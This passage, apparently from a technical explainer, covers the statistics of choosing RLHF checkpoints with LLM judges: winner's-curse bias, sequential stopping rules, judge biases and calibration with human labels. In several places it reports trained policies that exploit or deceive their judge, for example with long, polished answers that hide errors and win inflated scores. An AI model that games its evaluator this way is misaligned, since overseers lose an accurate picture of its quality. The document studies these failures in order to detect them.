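Reusing the same prompts makes the tests dependent, because a sample with unusually hard prompts lowers every checkpoint's win rate. False alarms then cluster in the same runs, so fewer runs have any. If the verdicts on any two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, the 64% falls to about 42%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 22%, still far above 5%.

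This bunching also makes a second consecutive alarm less convincing when both checks use the same prompts. A false alarm has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the same direction at the next check if the prompts are fresh, but about an 18% chance if they are reused and the correlation is 0.5.

### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Suppose a developer scores ten checkpoints on 100 fresh prompts each, and every checkpoint has a true win rate of 50% against the reference. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 5 points. The largest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest measured win rate will on average be about 7.7 points too high, or nearly 58%.

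Sharing prompts shrinks this bias, because only the errors that differ between checkpoints affect which one comes out highest. If every pair of checkpoints has a correlation of ρ, the bias is

1.54 × SE × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.65, that is 4.6 points. The shared error can still move all ten win rates up or down by several points, but it averages to zero over many possible samples.

When the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that fraction. If the errors are independent, it is the variance of the true win rates divided by the variance of the observed ones. Suppose the true win rates and the errors both have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-looking of ten checkpoints will then appear about 10.9 points better than the average checkpoint but really be about 5.4 points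 better, so it is still worth choosing.

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement when Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each loop kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current instructions on a small, reused set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the reused set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Picking one of ten checkpoints involves much less selection than these loops. A developer who keeps changing the training settings and rerunning whatever raises the win rate is doing something closer to them.

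Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied checkpoint choice in models trained to imitate example answers. Across 75 training runs, they used half of the test questions to choose the most accurate checkpoint. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 points on the other half. In a separate analysis of 60 mathematics runs, increasing the selection set from 32 questions to about 300 improved the chosen checkpoints' accuracy on independent questions by 0.32 points, but they still weren't clearly better than the last ones.

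Keeping the last checkpoint is riskier in RLHF because overoptimisation can leave it much worse than the best one. The results of Chang and colleagues apply better to a run whose win rate has levelled off, where searching for the best checkpoint may gain almost nothing.

Public leaderboards have a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates from 4,676 Arena matches that choosing the best of 27 variants can add 32 to 56 Elo points through noise, equivalent to winning 55% to 58% of comparisons with an equally good model.

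Retesting a chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts corrects for the luck that helped it get chosen, but not for the judge's errors. Suppose checkpoint A has a true win rate of 60% and checkpoint B 58%, but the judge overrates B by four points because its answers are longer. With enough prompts, the measured win rates will approach 60% for A and 62% for B, so a larger sample makes the developer more likely to choose B, the worse checkpoint.

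Choosing a checkpoint by its judged win rate is a mild form of optimisation against the judge. It is mild because the developer chooses once among ten policies, whereas best-of-ten sampling chooses again for every prompt. The optimisation becomes stronger if the developer also uses the judge to pick the reward model, the KL penalty and the random seed.

*PragReST* (2026), a project on understanding implied meaning, saved a checkpoint after every GRPO update and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. This fixed rule prevented hand-picking, and the final tests used separate benchmarks. However, the same judge marked the held-out questions and supplied the training reward, so the held-out accuracy could show that a policy had learned only the training questions, but not that it had learned to exploit the judge.

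### Finding the peak

Suppose six checkpoints have true win rates of 50%, 58%, 63%, 64%, 60% and 52% against the starting model, and the judge makes no errors. Quality peaks at the fourth checkpoint, but the sixth still beats the starting model. A developer who tests only for win rates below 50% would therefore miss the decline. Detecting it requires comparing the later checkpoints with the fourth.

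The table shows roughly how many prompts per checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting each difference in a single planned test.

| True win rates | Different prompts for each checkpoint | Same prompts for both | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% and 63% | 36,000 | 12,000 | 17,000 |
| 64% and 60% | 2,300 | 970 | 1,100 |
| 64% and 52% | 260 | 160 | 130 |

The same-prompts column assumes that the two checkpoints get different verdicts on 15%, 20% and 30% of prompts, from top to bottom. The direct comparison assumes a Bradley-Terry model with the same lead on every prompt. Because these assumptions differ, the small gaps between the last two columns aren't evidence that either method is better.

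A developer rarely needs to distinguish a 64% win rate from 63%, since the wrong choice lowers the win rate by only one point. With 200 different prompts for each checkpoint, a checkpoint with a true win rate of 60% will score at least as high as one at 64% about 20% of the time. A checkpoint at 52% will do so less than 1% of the time. A small check can therefore rule out a badly overoptimised checkpoint without locating the exact peak.

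Comparing each new win rate with the highest so far introduces another error. In the earlier example of ten equally good checkpoints on fresh prompts, the highest win rate was 7.7 points too high on average. An eleventh checkpoint of the same quality would therefore appear 7.7 points worse on average. The developer can avoid this by testing both checkpoints on prompts that were not used to choose the earlier one.

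### Stopping rules and sequential tests

The simplest protection is a rule written before training starts. It should state how many checks there will be, which checkpoints each check compares, how many prompts each check uses, what result counts as an alarm and how the developer will respond to one.

The developer can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by dividing it equally among the checks (the Bonferroni correction). With twenty checks, each gets 0.25%, so a difference must reach 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power then takes about 90% more prompts.

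This works regardless of how the tests depend on one another, but Arawjo considers it too strict for comparisons that share prompts. The shares don't have to be equal. Giving 0.1% to each of the first ten checks and 0.4% to each of the last ten still adds up to 5%, and it makes the check more sensitive late in training, when overoptimisation is more likely.

Statisticians have long studied a related problem, in which the sample grows between tests. Abraham Wald described a test in 1945 that continues until the evidence favours one of two hypotheses, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. Medical researchers needed a method that didn't require a check after every patient, because they usually look at a trial's results every few months.

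Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers repeatedly test all the data collected so far. He also calculated the stricter level that each test needs for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

| Number of tests | Overall rate if each test uses 5% | Level needed for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

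The overall false-positive rate for twenty tests is 25%, rather than the 64% expected if the tests were independent, because each test includes all the earlier patients. Researchers have to fix the number of tests in advance. Pocock applied the five-test rule to a lymphoma trial whose final p-value was between the rule's threshold of 0.0158 and 0.05, and judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

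These levels suit a comparison between two saved checkpoints. They don't apply directly to a series of checkpoints, because each checkpoint is a different policy, whereas the treatments in a trial stay the same while the sample grows. Suppose the judge compares two saved checkpoints directly on up to 1,000 prompts, in five batches of 200, and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.0158. A win rate of 58.5% is enough to stop after the first batch, and 53.8% is enough after the fifth. A single test on all 1,000 prompts would require 53.1%, so the option of stopping early raises the win rate needed at the full sample by only 0.7 percentage points.

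*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes O'Brien and Fleming's threshold, which starts high and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With five tests, it falls from about 4.6 standard errors to 2.04. Testing therefore stops early only for a very large difference, and the final test is almost as sensitive as an ordinary one.

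Later methods use an error-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% error allowance researchers may have used by the time they have collected a given share of the data. They can then change when they test without starting again. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that planned tests at 25%, 50% and 75% of its data. The trial stopped at the first test, with a p-value of 0.004 against a threshold of 0.0125.

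A developer who wants to check the results after every verdict can use a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% interval has its stated coverage at one sample size chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence's guarantee covers every sample size at once, so the developer can stop at any point and for any reason. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) develops versions that need few assumptions about the data.

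One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a betting game. Suppose the judge compares an earlier checkpoint directly with the current one. The developer starts with one unit of money and, for each prompt, bets 20% of the money they have on the earlier checkpoint at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8.

If the checkpoints are evenly matched, the expected amount of money never grows, and a result called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. If the earlier checkpoint wins 63 of the first 100 comparisons, the developer has

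1.2^63 × 0.8^37 = 25 units

and can reject an even match. A one-sided test planned for exactly 100 prompts would need only 59 wins. To get a confidence sequence, the developer plays a similar game against every possible win rate, usually betting in both directions, and keeps the win rates against which the money has not reached 20 units.

Researchers have recently applied this to language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used earlier models' results to choose informative benchmark questions for a new model, although random selection sometimes worked better. The method in *CELEUS* (2026) also selects questions and stops once the interval is narrow enough. It needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the baselines.

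Both methods evaluate one fixed model, so a developer would need a new confidence sequence for each checkpoint and would still have to divide the 5% among the checkpoints. Being able to stop at any time also requires a larger sample. Kotawala found that it multiplied the required sample by 2.15 on a benchmark of 12,032 questions. Confidence sequences are most attractive when the difference may be large enough to stop early.

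### Confirming an alarm on fresh prompts

A two-stage check suits a training run better, because it uses large samples only when something looks wrong. For example:

1. At each check, the judge compares the new checkpoint with the best earlier one on 200 prompts.
2. A win rate below 45.5% for the new checkpoint raises an alarm. If the two are equally good, this happens 10% of the time.
3. After an alarm, both checkpoints answer 800 fresh prompts.
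4. The developer confirms the decline if the new checkpoint wins less than 46.5% of these comparisons, which has a 2.5% chance of happening if the two are equally good.

The chance of confirming a decline that hasn't happened is 10% × 2.5%, or 0.25% per check, and at most 5% over twenty checks. If nothing was wrong, those twenty checks would take about 5,600 comparisons on average, whereas using 1,000 prompts every time would take 20,000. False alarms will be more common if the earlier checkpoint was chosen because it happened to do well on the same 200 prompts, but that luck won't carry over to the second sample.

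In the six-checkpoint example, assuming the Bradley-Terry model and the same lead on every prompt, comparing the fifth checkpoint with the fourth raises an alarm 47% of the time. The second stage confirms 67% of those alarms, so the chance of detecting the decline at the fifth checkpoint is 31%. At the sixth checkpoint, the chance is about 99%.

The developer shouldn't add the first 200 verdicts to the 800, because an unusually low win rate in those 200 triggered the alarm. Each confirmation also needs new prompts, or the confirmation set gradually becomes another selection set.

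Hu and Tang tried adding a confirmation step by splitting a small, reused set of questions in two. Their loops chose the best rewrite of the instructions on one half and accepted it only if it also beat the current instructions on the other half. With 16 questions in total, the final instructions were on average 1.6 points less accurate than without the confirmation step (standard error 1.2 points). Eight questions are too few to confirm much, so the confirmation step needs its own prompts rather than half of a small set.

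Their other remedy, which worked better, was to score the first and final instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. A developer can do the same with the chosen checkpoint before publishing its win rate, preferably with more than 64 prompts.

### False alarms and late detection

A false alarm costs little if training continues during the second stage. At Lambert's price of less than one cent per label, 800 comparisons cost under $8, plus the cost of generating the answers. Pausing the run also leaves expensive hardware idle. Abandoning the run can be much worse. The developer in the six-checkpoint example would lose six points of win rate by stopping for good at the second checkpoint.

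Late detection mainly wastes computation if the developer saved earlier checkpoints and can return to the peak. It is more serious if those checkpoints are gone, or if the declining policy is already answering users or writing training data for another model. A first alarm is therefore usually a reason to save the current checkpoint and run the second stage rather than end the run. Ciolino and colleagues similarly recommend that monitoring boards for clinical trials treat stopping thresholds as guidance rather than binding rules.

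The interval between checks limits how soon the developer can notice a problem. With a check every 100 updates, a sudden drop can go unnoticed for up to 100 updates even if every check is perfect. If each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting the drop, the average delay is about 150 updates, compared with about 61 if the chance is 90%. Delays can be longer when every check uses the same prompts, because prompts that fail to reveal the drop at one check are likely to fail again at the next.

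If the total number of comparisons is fixed, checking more often leaves fewer prompts for each check. Small, frequent checks work for detecting a sudden collapse, which is visible even in a small sample. They are less suited to detecting a slow decline, because halving the interval between checks also roughly halves the drop in quality between neighbouring checkpoints. The developer can check for both by running a small comparison often and, less often, a larger one against a much older checkpoint.

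## How judge error distorts the win rate

Fresh prompts and stopping rules protect a developer against chance, but not against a judge that keeps making the same kind of mistake.

### The error equation

Suppose that people have a preference on every prompt and that the judge never declares a tie. People prefer the policy's answer on a share θ of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on a fraction q1 of those prompts (its sensitivity). On the other prompts, people prefer the reference's answer. The judge agrees on a fraction q0 of these (its specificity) and wrongly picks the policy's answer on the rest. Over a very large sample, the judged win rate is the sum of the real wins and the mistaken ones:

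w = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

If the true win rate is 60% and the judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, then

w = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

Out of 100 prompts, the judge misses 12 real wins and adds 8 false ones. Subtracting one half from both sides of the equation separates two effects:

w − ½ = J × (θ − ½) + (q1 − q0) / 2, where J = q1 + q0 − 1

The first term shrinks the policy's measured lead. With J = 0.6, a true lead of 10 points over an even match appears as 6 points. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the measured lead, so the developer needs roughly 540 prompts to detect it instead of 194, about 2.8 times as many.

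The second term shifts every win rate by the same amount. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 also has a J of 0.6, but it reports an even match as 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with these error rates overstates true values below 75% and understates those above. That paper covers judges that mark single answers right or wrong, but Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the same equation holds for win rates.

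If q1 and q0 stay the same throughout a run and J is positive, the judged win rate rises and falls with the true one, although its level is unreliable.

### When the error changes during training

Training changes the policy's answers, and that can change how often the judge gets them right. Consider two checkpoints against the same reference:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
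| True win rate (θ) | 55% | 45% |
| Sensitivity (q1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specificity (q0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Judged win rate (w) | 53% | 58% |

The policy has become worse than the reference, yet its judged win rate has risen by five points. Using more prompts would make this wrong result look more certain. The 95% interval around 58% runs from 51% to 65% on 200 prompts and from 57% to 59% on 10,000, and the true value of 45% is below both intervals. A smaller change in the judge could hide the decline completely, since a specificity of 0.69 at the late checkpoint would leave the judged win rate at 53%.

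Specificity can fall even if the policy never learns to deceive the judge. Early in training, the policy's losing answers may be short or off the point, which makes them easy to spot. Later they may be long, tidy and confident, with one serious mistake in the middle that the same judge is more likely to miss.

A test on ordinary pairs of answers may not reveal this. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, edited pairs that people had already compared. In most of their tests, they added a superficially attractive feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Two reward models tested as judges each matched the human label on 83% of the original pairs. After the edits, 11% of one model's correct verdicts became wrong, compared with 23% of the other's.

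### Position, length, formatting and self-preference

The next table gives the share of correct verdicts overturned in three of Zhou and colleagues' tests. The position test moved the better answer from first place to second, the length test made the worse answer longer and the better one shorter, and the formatting test made the worse answer look more polished.

| Judge | Position | Length | Formatting |
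|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 66% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 41% | 22% |
| Kimi K2 | 25% | 13% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 9% | 31% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 23% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% | 11% | 22% |

Newer models have since replaced all of these judges, but the pattern is still useful. The stronger judges are much less affected by the order of the answers than GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but they still make many mistakes when the worse answer is longer or better formatted.

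**Position bias** seems to persist when two answers are close in quality and the judge has to name a winner, as TRL's pairwise judges do. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made 15 judges choose between different answers and found strong position effects even in recent models. They estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first of two otherwise equal answers about 80% of the time and GPT-5.1 about 72%, while DeepSeek-chat would pick the second about 92% of the time. In Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared pairs of identical answers and none favored either position by more than 4 percentage points, but they could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on identical texts.

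Even when the order of the responses is random, position bias lowers both sensitivity and specificity, which pulls the win rate toward 50%. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't recover the information the judge failed to use. When Soumik counted split verdicts as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human labels 4.7 percentage points more often. Part of that gain may come from pairs that people had also labeled as ties.

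Length bias distorts the win rate more during training because the policy's answers often get longer. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. If the policy's answer is longer on half the prompts, the bias cancels out and the measured win rate is 50%. If training makes the policy's answer longer on 90% of prompts, the measured win rate rises to 66%, even though the answers are still equally good.

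Soumik measured length bias with 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on each figure can be as large as 0.28, so the last three judges may have no length bias. Xu and colleagues found in a separate test that GPT-4o mini always chose an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration over the same answer without it, yet marked down obvious filler. Such a judge favors apparent substance, which word count measures only roughly.

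**Formatting bias** was the largest in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold) over the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for those four judges. Readers may like some formatting, but evidently less than the judges do.

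**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models. It matters most when only one side of the comparison comes from the judge's family. If the policy and the reference both started from the same model, much of the effect should cancel. Evidence on its size is mixed. Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs of answers from Gemini and Claude, and found that they varied and did not consistently favour their own family. Using a judge from a different family is still a sensible precaution, as is checking whose answers or labels went into the policy's training data. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites work on "preference leakage", in which a judge also favours models that learned from similar data.

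### When a length correction removes real quality

The usual treatment for length bias is a statistical adjustment. The developer fits a model in which the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

quality gap + c × length gap + position effect

and then drops the length term to get a "length-controlled" result. The difficulty is in finding c. Suppose long answers usually beat short ones. The judge may be rewarding length, or the long answers may be better. Adding one point to the quality of every long answer and taking one point off c leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so the verdicts cannot settle which explanation is right.

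Xu and colleagues prove that verdicts cannot determine c in any model that gives each answer its own quality score. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made no difference. Software still reports a value for c because the fitting method starts from the assumption that quality and length are unrelated.

That assumption works when extra length adds no substance. In pools of answers where the researchers had added empty elaboration regardless of quality, the correction helped five of the cheaper judges find 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. It changed little for most of the stronger judges, which had little bias to remove.

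The correction does harm where longer answers really are better. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, it lowered from 52% to 43% the share of the best summaries that the judge's ranking found. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, the share fell from 58% to 52%. The 2026 results also include a success on one part of LLMBar, a benchmark whose worse answers look appealing on the surface. Correcting for length and format there raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%, but the researchers used human labels, not just the judge's verdicts, to fit the correction.

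During RLHF, a policy may learn to pad its answers and to include more useful detail in the same run. An automatic length correction would then subtract some of the real improvement. One way to separate the two effects is to write the same content at two lengths and have the judge compare the versions, because any preference must then come from the length. Another is to keep the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. In 6,000 simulated decisions with ten labels each, this rule never enabled the correction in a pool where length was a real sign of quality. However, it enabled the correction in only 34% of the pools where length was a spurious sign, or 59% with 40 labels.

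### Comparing judges with people

The direct way to find out how much error remains is to have people judge some of the same pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example, in which people and GPT-4 compared three sets of Reddit summaries with those of a PPO policy. People preferred the DPO policy's summaries 58% of the time, those of a model that had only imitated examples 43% of the time, and those of PPO at a high sampling temperature 17% of the time. GPT-4, using the better of two prompts, preferred them 54%, 32% and 12% of the time, respectively.

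GPT-4 put the three policies in the right order, which is what the researchers needed, but its errors don't fit constant values of q1 and q0. From the imitation model to DPO, the human win rate rises by 15 points and GPT-4's by 22. If the error rates were constant, the judged gap would be J times the true gap, and J can't exceed 1. GPT-4's accuracy may have differed between the policies, though chance may also have contributed.

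More recent judges don't agree with people much more closely. Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and the best combination of judge and method matched the human label 71% of the time. Ties counted as a third verdict, so guessing would score about 33%. Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini all matched about 84% of labels, but most of their tests used only pairs on which another strong model agreed with the human label, which were probably easier. On 500 pairs chosen without this filter, the same three judges matched 73% to 74%.

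If a judge is right 74% of the time whichever answer is better, J is 0.48 and a true win rate of 60% appears as about 55%. The judge's real J may be somewhat higher, because one person's label is also an imperfect guide to what most people prefer.

Significance tests on the win rate can be unreliable even when the judge's agreement rate is high. In Arawjo's simulations, researchers who ran statistical tests on raw judge scores got too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Even for yes-or-no scores, high agreement did not remove the risk entirely.

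A judge that agrees with people on 95% of pairs can still give different win rates to two policies that are both exactly as good as the reference. If its mistakes on the first policy fall equally on both sides, the measured win rate is 50%. If every mistake on the second favours the policy (q1 = 1, q0 = 0.9), the measured win rate is 55%, which on 1,000 prompts is 3.2 standard errors above an even match. Agreement is 95% in both cases because it doesn't depend on which side the mistakes help.

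Agreement also looks better than it is if the developer measures it on the examples used to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) tuned the instructions of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5. The judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If its scores on those 15 stayed the same, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because engineers scored the 15 directories used for tuning and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. The drop is still a good reason to keep one set of human labels for writing the judge's instructions and another for measuring its errors.

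Four rounds of rewriting the rubric brought Wahi no improvement. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, instead of after, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That change is easy to try, although the gain is five directories out of 54.

### Correcting the win rate with human labels

With calibration labels, which are human verdicts on a random subset of the judged pairs, a developer can estimate the true win rate. The older of two common methods is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease screening, where tests also make mistakes. It rearranges the error equation:

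1. People compare the answers in the calibration pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Among the pairs where people prefer the policy's answer, the share on which the judge agrees estimates q1. Among the others, the share on which it agrees estimates q0.
3. The corrected win rate is (w + q0 − 1) / J.

Suppose people prefer the policy on 60 of 100 calibration pairs. The judge agrees with them on 48 of those 60 pairs and on 32 of the other 40, so its agreement rate is 0.8 in both groups. If the judge then gives the policy a win rate of 56% on 400 further pairs, the corrected win rate is (0.56 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%.

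The correction removes the bias on average but makes the estimate noisier, because q1 and q0 are themselves estimates and the formula divides every error by J. Lee and colleagues give the variance for n judged pairs and separate calibration pairs, of which people award m1 to the policy and m0 to the reference:

[w(1 − w)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

In the example, this makes the 95% interval 60% plus or minus about 15 points. The 100 human labels alone give 60% plus or minus 10 points. An unlimited number of judged pairs would only narrow the corrected interval to plus or minus 13 points. For a policy that is level with the reference, the judge has to be right more than about 85% of the time before this method can give a narrower interval than a plain average of the same human labels. The method's main attraction is that a developer can reuse q1 and q0 for other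 policies, provided the judge is equally accurate on them.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. The estimate is

h + λ × (w_all − w_lab)

where h is the human win rate on the labelled pairs, w_lab is the judge's win rate on those pairs, and w_all is its win rate on all the pairs. Suppose the judge compares 500 pairs and people label 50. People prefer the policy on 52% of the 50, the judge prefers it on 58% of the same 50, and the judge's figure for all 500 is 55%. The labelled pairs thus seem to have suited the policy slightly better than usual. With λ = 0.6, the estimate is 52% + 0.6 × (55% − 58%), or 50.2%.

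The best weight λ depends on how informative the judge is, and near an even match it is close to J. A poor judge therefore has little influence, and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. A version called PPI++ estimates the best λ from the data. Rogan-Gladen instead divides by J, so its estimate varies widely when the judge is poor.

### How many labels a judge can save

Let ρ be the correlation between human and judge verdicts on the same pair. The judge can account for a share ρ² of the variation in human verdicts. If people label N_lab pairs out of N, prediction-powered inference multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N). Each label is then worth

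1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

ordinary labels. With ρ² = 0.4 and 50 labels among 500 pairs, that is 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9), or 1.56, so the 50 labels act like about 78. The next table gives the equivalent for other judges. The accuracies assume an even match and a judge that is equally accurate on both sides.

| ρ² | Judge's accuracy | 50 labels among 500 pairs act like | 50 labels with unlimited judged pairs act like |
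|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 61 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 82% | 78 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 89% | 109 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 179 | 250 |

Arawjo advises using a judge this way only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers judges below 0.2 too poor to use. Judges that agree with people on 73% or 74% of pairs have a ρ² of about 0.2, just clearing the lower limit, and increase the effective number of human labels by about a quarter. His package's minimum sample of 15 applies to human labels too.

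With 78 human labels, the margin of error is still about 11 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points with the same judge would take about 246 human labels among 2,460 judged pairs. The raw win rate on 500 pairs has a margin of only 4.4 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias.

According to Feuer and colleagues' summary, *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* shows that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its bias can at best halve the number of true labels required. The result concerns tasks with right and wrong answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to win rates, but the formula above gives a similar limit. When two models are evenly matched, a judge has to agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to save more than half the labels. In the MT-Bench study, two people agreed with each other on only 81%.

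Better statistics can make estimates from a small set of human labels somewhat more accurate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, and allow only error rates that are reasonably consistent with the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces noise. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence and let the error rates differ between groups, the reduction reached about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest, but even a 30% reduction is equivalent to having only about 1.4 times as many labels.

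### Why old labels may not suit a new checkpoint

Human labels are expensive, so a developer may measure q1 and q0 only once, early in training, and apply them to every later checkpoint. In the earlier example of a policy that declines from 55% to 45%, the early labels give q1 = q0 = 0.8. These values adjust the early checkpoint's win rate from 53% to the true 55%, but they adjust the late checkpoint's from 58% to (0.58 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 63%. The corrected win rate therefore rises by eight points and the raw one by five, while the true one falls by ten.

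The algebra explains why the correction backfires. When two policies share one pair of error rates, q0 cancels and the corrected gap between them is

(w_A − w_B) / J

Since J lies between 0 and 1, a shared correction can enlarge the judged gap but never reverse it. If the judge ranks the two policies in the wrong order, the correction makes the gap in the wrong direction larger.

Fiedler found such a case in the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, marked each model's answers as right or wrong. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, which excluded the true difference.

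Separate calibration for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from a 64-point deficit for Gemma to a 53-point lead. PPI++, which also used labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points. The PPI++ interval, from 6 to 24 points, still missed the true lead.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them before applying the same calibration to both. An interval for that difference that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing a calibration, but sharing one can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On the benchmark's mathematics questions, the same two models were almost equal, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a tie.

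These were two different models answering exam questions, and two checkpoints of one policy should usually resemble each other more. But RLHF moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, which may include the features that mislead the judge. Labels from an early checkpoint may therefore be least reliable late in training, when the developer most needs them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in specificity from 0.8 to 0.6, the developer needs about 80 pairs from each checkpoint on which people prefer the reference, which means labelling roughly 160 pairs from each.

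To choose between two checkpoints without relying on a shared calibration, the developer can have the judge compare their answers directly and have people label a random subset of those pairs. If the judge is right 80% of the time, labeling 150 of 1,000 pairs gives an estimate about as precise as 216 human labels would give without the judge. If people prefer the later checkpoint's answers only 40% of the time, the developer then has slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting that they favor the earlier one.

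## What the check has caught and missed in published runs

Judges have caught collapsed policies in some published runs, but in one run they gave near-top scores to a policy that had learned to deceive them. The difference depends more on whether the judge makes the same errors as the reward model than on the number of prompts, which explains little of it.

### People and simulated judges under overoptimisation

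OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts used human judges. As training pushed policies harder toward high reward scores, the judges preferred the summaries more often at first and then less often, while the reward model kept predicting improvement.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for testing methods that learn from preferences, made a similar comparison for general instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers compared answers from a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The researchers trained a reward model on those preferences and optimised against it by several methods, including PPO and best-of-n. The crowdworkers then compared the resulting answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions.

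When people supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, the win rate rose with the reward score up to a point and then fell. The human verdicts on one policy cost $242, or about 30 cents each. With 805 prompts, and without pairing the results by prompt, a comparison of two checkpoints with win rates near 50% has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 7 percentage points. With 50 prompts, the drop would have to be about 28 points for the same chance of detection.

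The researchers repeated the experiment with two kinds of simulated annotator. The first, a pool of 13 built from different models and prompts, with a quarter of the training preferences flipped at random, reproduced the rise and fall in win rates. The second, GPT-4 with a single prompt, supplied both the training preferences and the verdicts, and its win rates showed no decline. A developer relying on the GPT-4 check would have kept optimising for too long and ranked best-of-1,024 well above PPO, which contradicts the human results.

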